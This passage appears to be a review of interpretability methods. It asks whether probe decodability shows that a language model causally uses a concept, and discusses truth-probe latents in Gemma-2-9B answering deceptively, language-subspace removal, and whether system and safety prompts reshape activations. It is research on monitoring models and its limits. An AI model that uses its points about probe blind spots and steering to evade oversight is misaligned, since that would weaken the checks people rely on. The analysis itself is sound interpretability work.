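All four meanings of location concern what a researcher can read. To conclude that the model uses the category at that place, an argument needs more premises:

1. A readout finds the category in these activations on held-out examples.
2. It responds to the category itself, not to another property that accompanies it in the dataset.
3. Later parts of the model read the same information from the same directions.
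4. That information changes the output in question.

A good probe score supports only the first premise. Control tasks, word-count baselines and shifted test data help test the second. Testing the last two requires an intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard one, introduced by Elazar and colleagues, who located a feature with a probe, removed its directions and measured how the model's performance changed.

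A probe's weights can't replace an experiment that changes the activation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) derives the difference between the effect a probe implies and the effect of adding a fixed amount to the activation. One part of the difference vanishes if the activations are Gaussian. The other is an omitted-variable term, which arises when a predictor's estimated effect includes the effect of something else that varies with it.

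The third and fourth premises can fail even when the first two seem secure. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small transformers that process nested brackets, a task for which researchers can compute the correct mechanism. Probes on the residual stream could read nesting depth and distance, but removing the subspaces they read from had almost no effect on performance. Blocking attention to the most recent unclosed bracket (the top of the stack) made performance collapse.

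Whether the premises hold also depends on which part of the model reads the activation. In PolarBERT, removing the latent for bright, clean events changed the error of the predicted direction by 0.034 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated latents. Replacing the whole activation with its average changed the prediction by 56 degrees. The researchers also removed 194 latents with similar responses, in case the information was spread over many latents. This also had almost no effect in three of four SAEs.

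They then trained a second output on the same frozen activations to predict how large the direction error would be. This time, removing the single latent raised the predicted error by about 36%. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the second output is in effect a probe trained to find whatever predicts the error, and bright, clean events are easier to reconstruct. But it does show that information can be "represented but not used" for one output and still be used by another.

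### Latents that a truth probe reads

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested the third and fourth premises latent by latent. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". At layer 20, a fixed truth direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

One ranking ordered the 16,384 latents of an SAE by how closely their dictionary directions aligned with the probe. Another ordered them by how strongly a small change in each latent would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 latents of the two rankings had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

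The researchers then subtracted 16 latents at a time from the activation and counted how many answers changed:

| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 latents that best account for the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| 16 latents high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| 16 latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| 16 latents with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.055 |
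| 16 random latents | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of answers, so in this case the model uses the direction that the probe reads. The dissociation is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

The probe's weights alone don't show which individual latents affect the answers. The probe's score depends on the product of w·Dⱼ and the latent's value zⱼ, but the alignment ranking uses only w·Dⱼ. Removing the 16 latents in the table's first row, which takes both factors into account, changed almost as many answers as removing the entire direction. Inactivity only partly explains why the most aligned latents had less effect. Removing the latents high in both rankings changed twice as many answers as removing the most aligned ones, even though they made up only 5.7% of the activation's length, compared with 13.9% for the most aligned.

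Tiwari and colleagues also report that 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and treat this consistency as a sign of causal control. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements in that test, so there were far more of those answers to change. About 12% of the "True" answers changed and 4% of the "False" ones, a real imbalance but a much smaller one than 86 to 4. The study covers one model, one layer and one SAE, so the overlap of about 12% may not hold elsewhere.

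### A frozen probe fails and a retrained one succeeds

Removing a subspace tests use only if the removal takes the category with it. *Beyond Accuracy* checked this for language identity in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the same mathematics problems in eleven languages. The researchers estimated a ten-dimensional language subspace from the average activation of each language, and removed it with

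x′ = x − UUᵀx

where the ten columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. They then classified the edited activations with two kinds of probe. The frozen probe had learned its weights on unedited activations, while the retrained probe learned new ones after the edit. As a control, they removed ten principal components that they had found without language labels. Guessing gives 9%:

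| Model | Frozen probe, language subspace removed | Frozen probe, principal components removed | Retrained probe, either removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 18.6% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 29.1% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100% |

In the three models where the frozen probe's accuracy collapses, the language information is still present after the edit. The retrained probe's accuracy stayed above 99.7% at every layer, rank and strength tested, even after the removal of 100 directions found from translations. The frozen probe fails because the edit shifts its scores, here by w·UUᵀx, so the old boundaries no longer fit. The same problem made the topic-removal result of Deng and colleagues harder to interpret.

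The collapse isn't specific to language either, since removing high-variance components did the same damage. Removing ten random directions left the frozen probe at 100%, probably because they contain very little of the activation. Removing principal components is therefore a much better control here than removing random directions, which is too weak.

This makes either result of a removal experiment hard to interpret. If behaviour stays the same, the model may be using a surviving copy of the category. If behaviour changes, the edit may have damaged something else. *Beyond Accuracy* contains an example of the second problem. The edit to Qwen2.5 that gave the highest accuracy weakened the language subspace in the middle layers and strengthened it in the upper ones. Correct answers rose from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of replies in the requested language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. Switching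 the worked examples in the prompt to English or Chinese could produce the same kind of trade-off without editing the activations.

So the subspace affects the language of the reply, although it is far from the only place where language is readable. The probe tests edited one layer at a time and did not pass the result on to later layers, so they can't show whether the surviving information influences the reply.

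### Decodable at every layer, reorganised at a few

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared decodability with another measure of what happens inside a model. They wrote 20 system prompts, the instructions that precede a user's message, in five categories: minimal, persona, safety, format and subject area. They then ran 100 queries with each prompt in 17 models.

In 14 of the models, a linear probe identified the prompt's category at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8% and never less than 85%. Guessing gives 21%. They also measured how much each prompt rearranged the activations relative to one another, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be the activations of the same tokens without and with the prompt, one row per token, after subtracting the average of each column. Then

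CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations have the same arrangement up to rotation and scaling. They counted a layer as changed if its CKA was below 0.95. Persona prompts changed 50% of layers on average, format prompts 45%, safety prompts 7% and minimal prompts 5%.

Usama and Chang conclude that models encode safety prompts at every layer but don't deeply act on them. The two measurements fit that conclusion, but they also fit a simpler explanation. If a prompt adds the same vector to every token's activation, subtracting the column averages removes it, and CKA is exactly 1. A probe could still read the vector perfectly. Such a shift can also change behaviour a great deal, since adding a constant vector is a standard way to steer a model. A CKA near 1 therefore doesn't show that the model ignores an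 instruction. Their theorem also supports this, because it proves that CKA responds only to the square of a small change.

The probe achieved its high accuracy on the difference between a query's activations with and without the system prompt, rather than on ordinary activations. Taking this difference removes most of the variation between queries. The examples also came from only 19 prompts, and ordinary cross-validation over queries would put the same prompts in the training and test sets, so the probe could succeed by recognising the 19 wordings. Holding out whole prompts would test whether it recognises categories.

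Their causal test supports a narrower claim. They replaced activations at the five layers where they had changed most with those from a run without the system prompt, and did the same at the five layers where they had changed least. In 16 of 17 models, the first replacement had the larger effect on the output. But the test used ten coding queries and measured how much of the reply looked like code, so it is weak evidence about safety prompts. One would also expect a larger effect from replacing the activations that had changed most.

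### Has anyone compared all five?

No published study appears to run all five readouts on the same activations. Several come close:

| Study | Full probe | PCA | Class averages | Random | SAE | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Yes | First component only | Yes | No | Yes | Reading |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Reading |
| Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Reading |
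| Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues | Yes | Single component | No | No | Yes | Reading |
| Liu and Han | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Reading |
| Appapogu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Steering |

*Steering Awareness* (2025) derives vectors by logistic regression, PCA, LDA, differences between averages, and random choice. It doesn't use an SAE, and it applies the vectors to steer a model instead of reading from it.

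Random projection is the readout these studies most often omit, so most of them can't show whether arbitrary directions would have done as well. Combining results from separate studies isn't a reliable substitute, because the studies also differ in layers, pooling and tuning.
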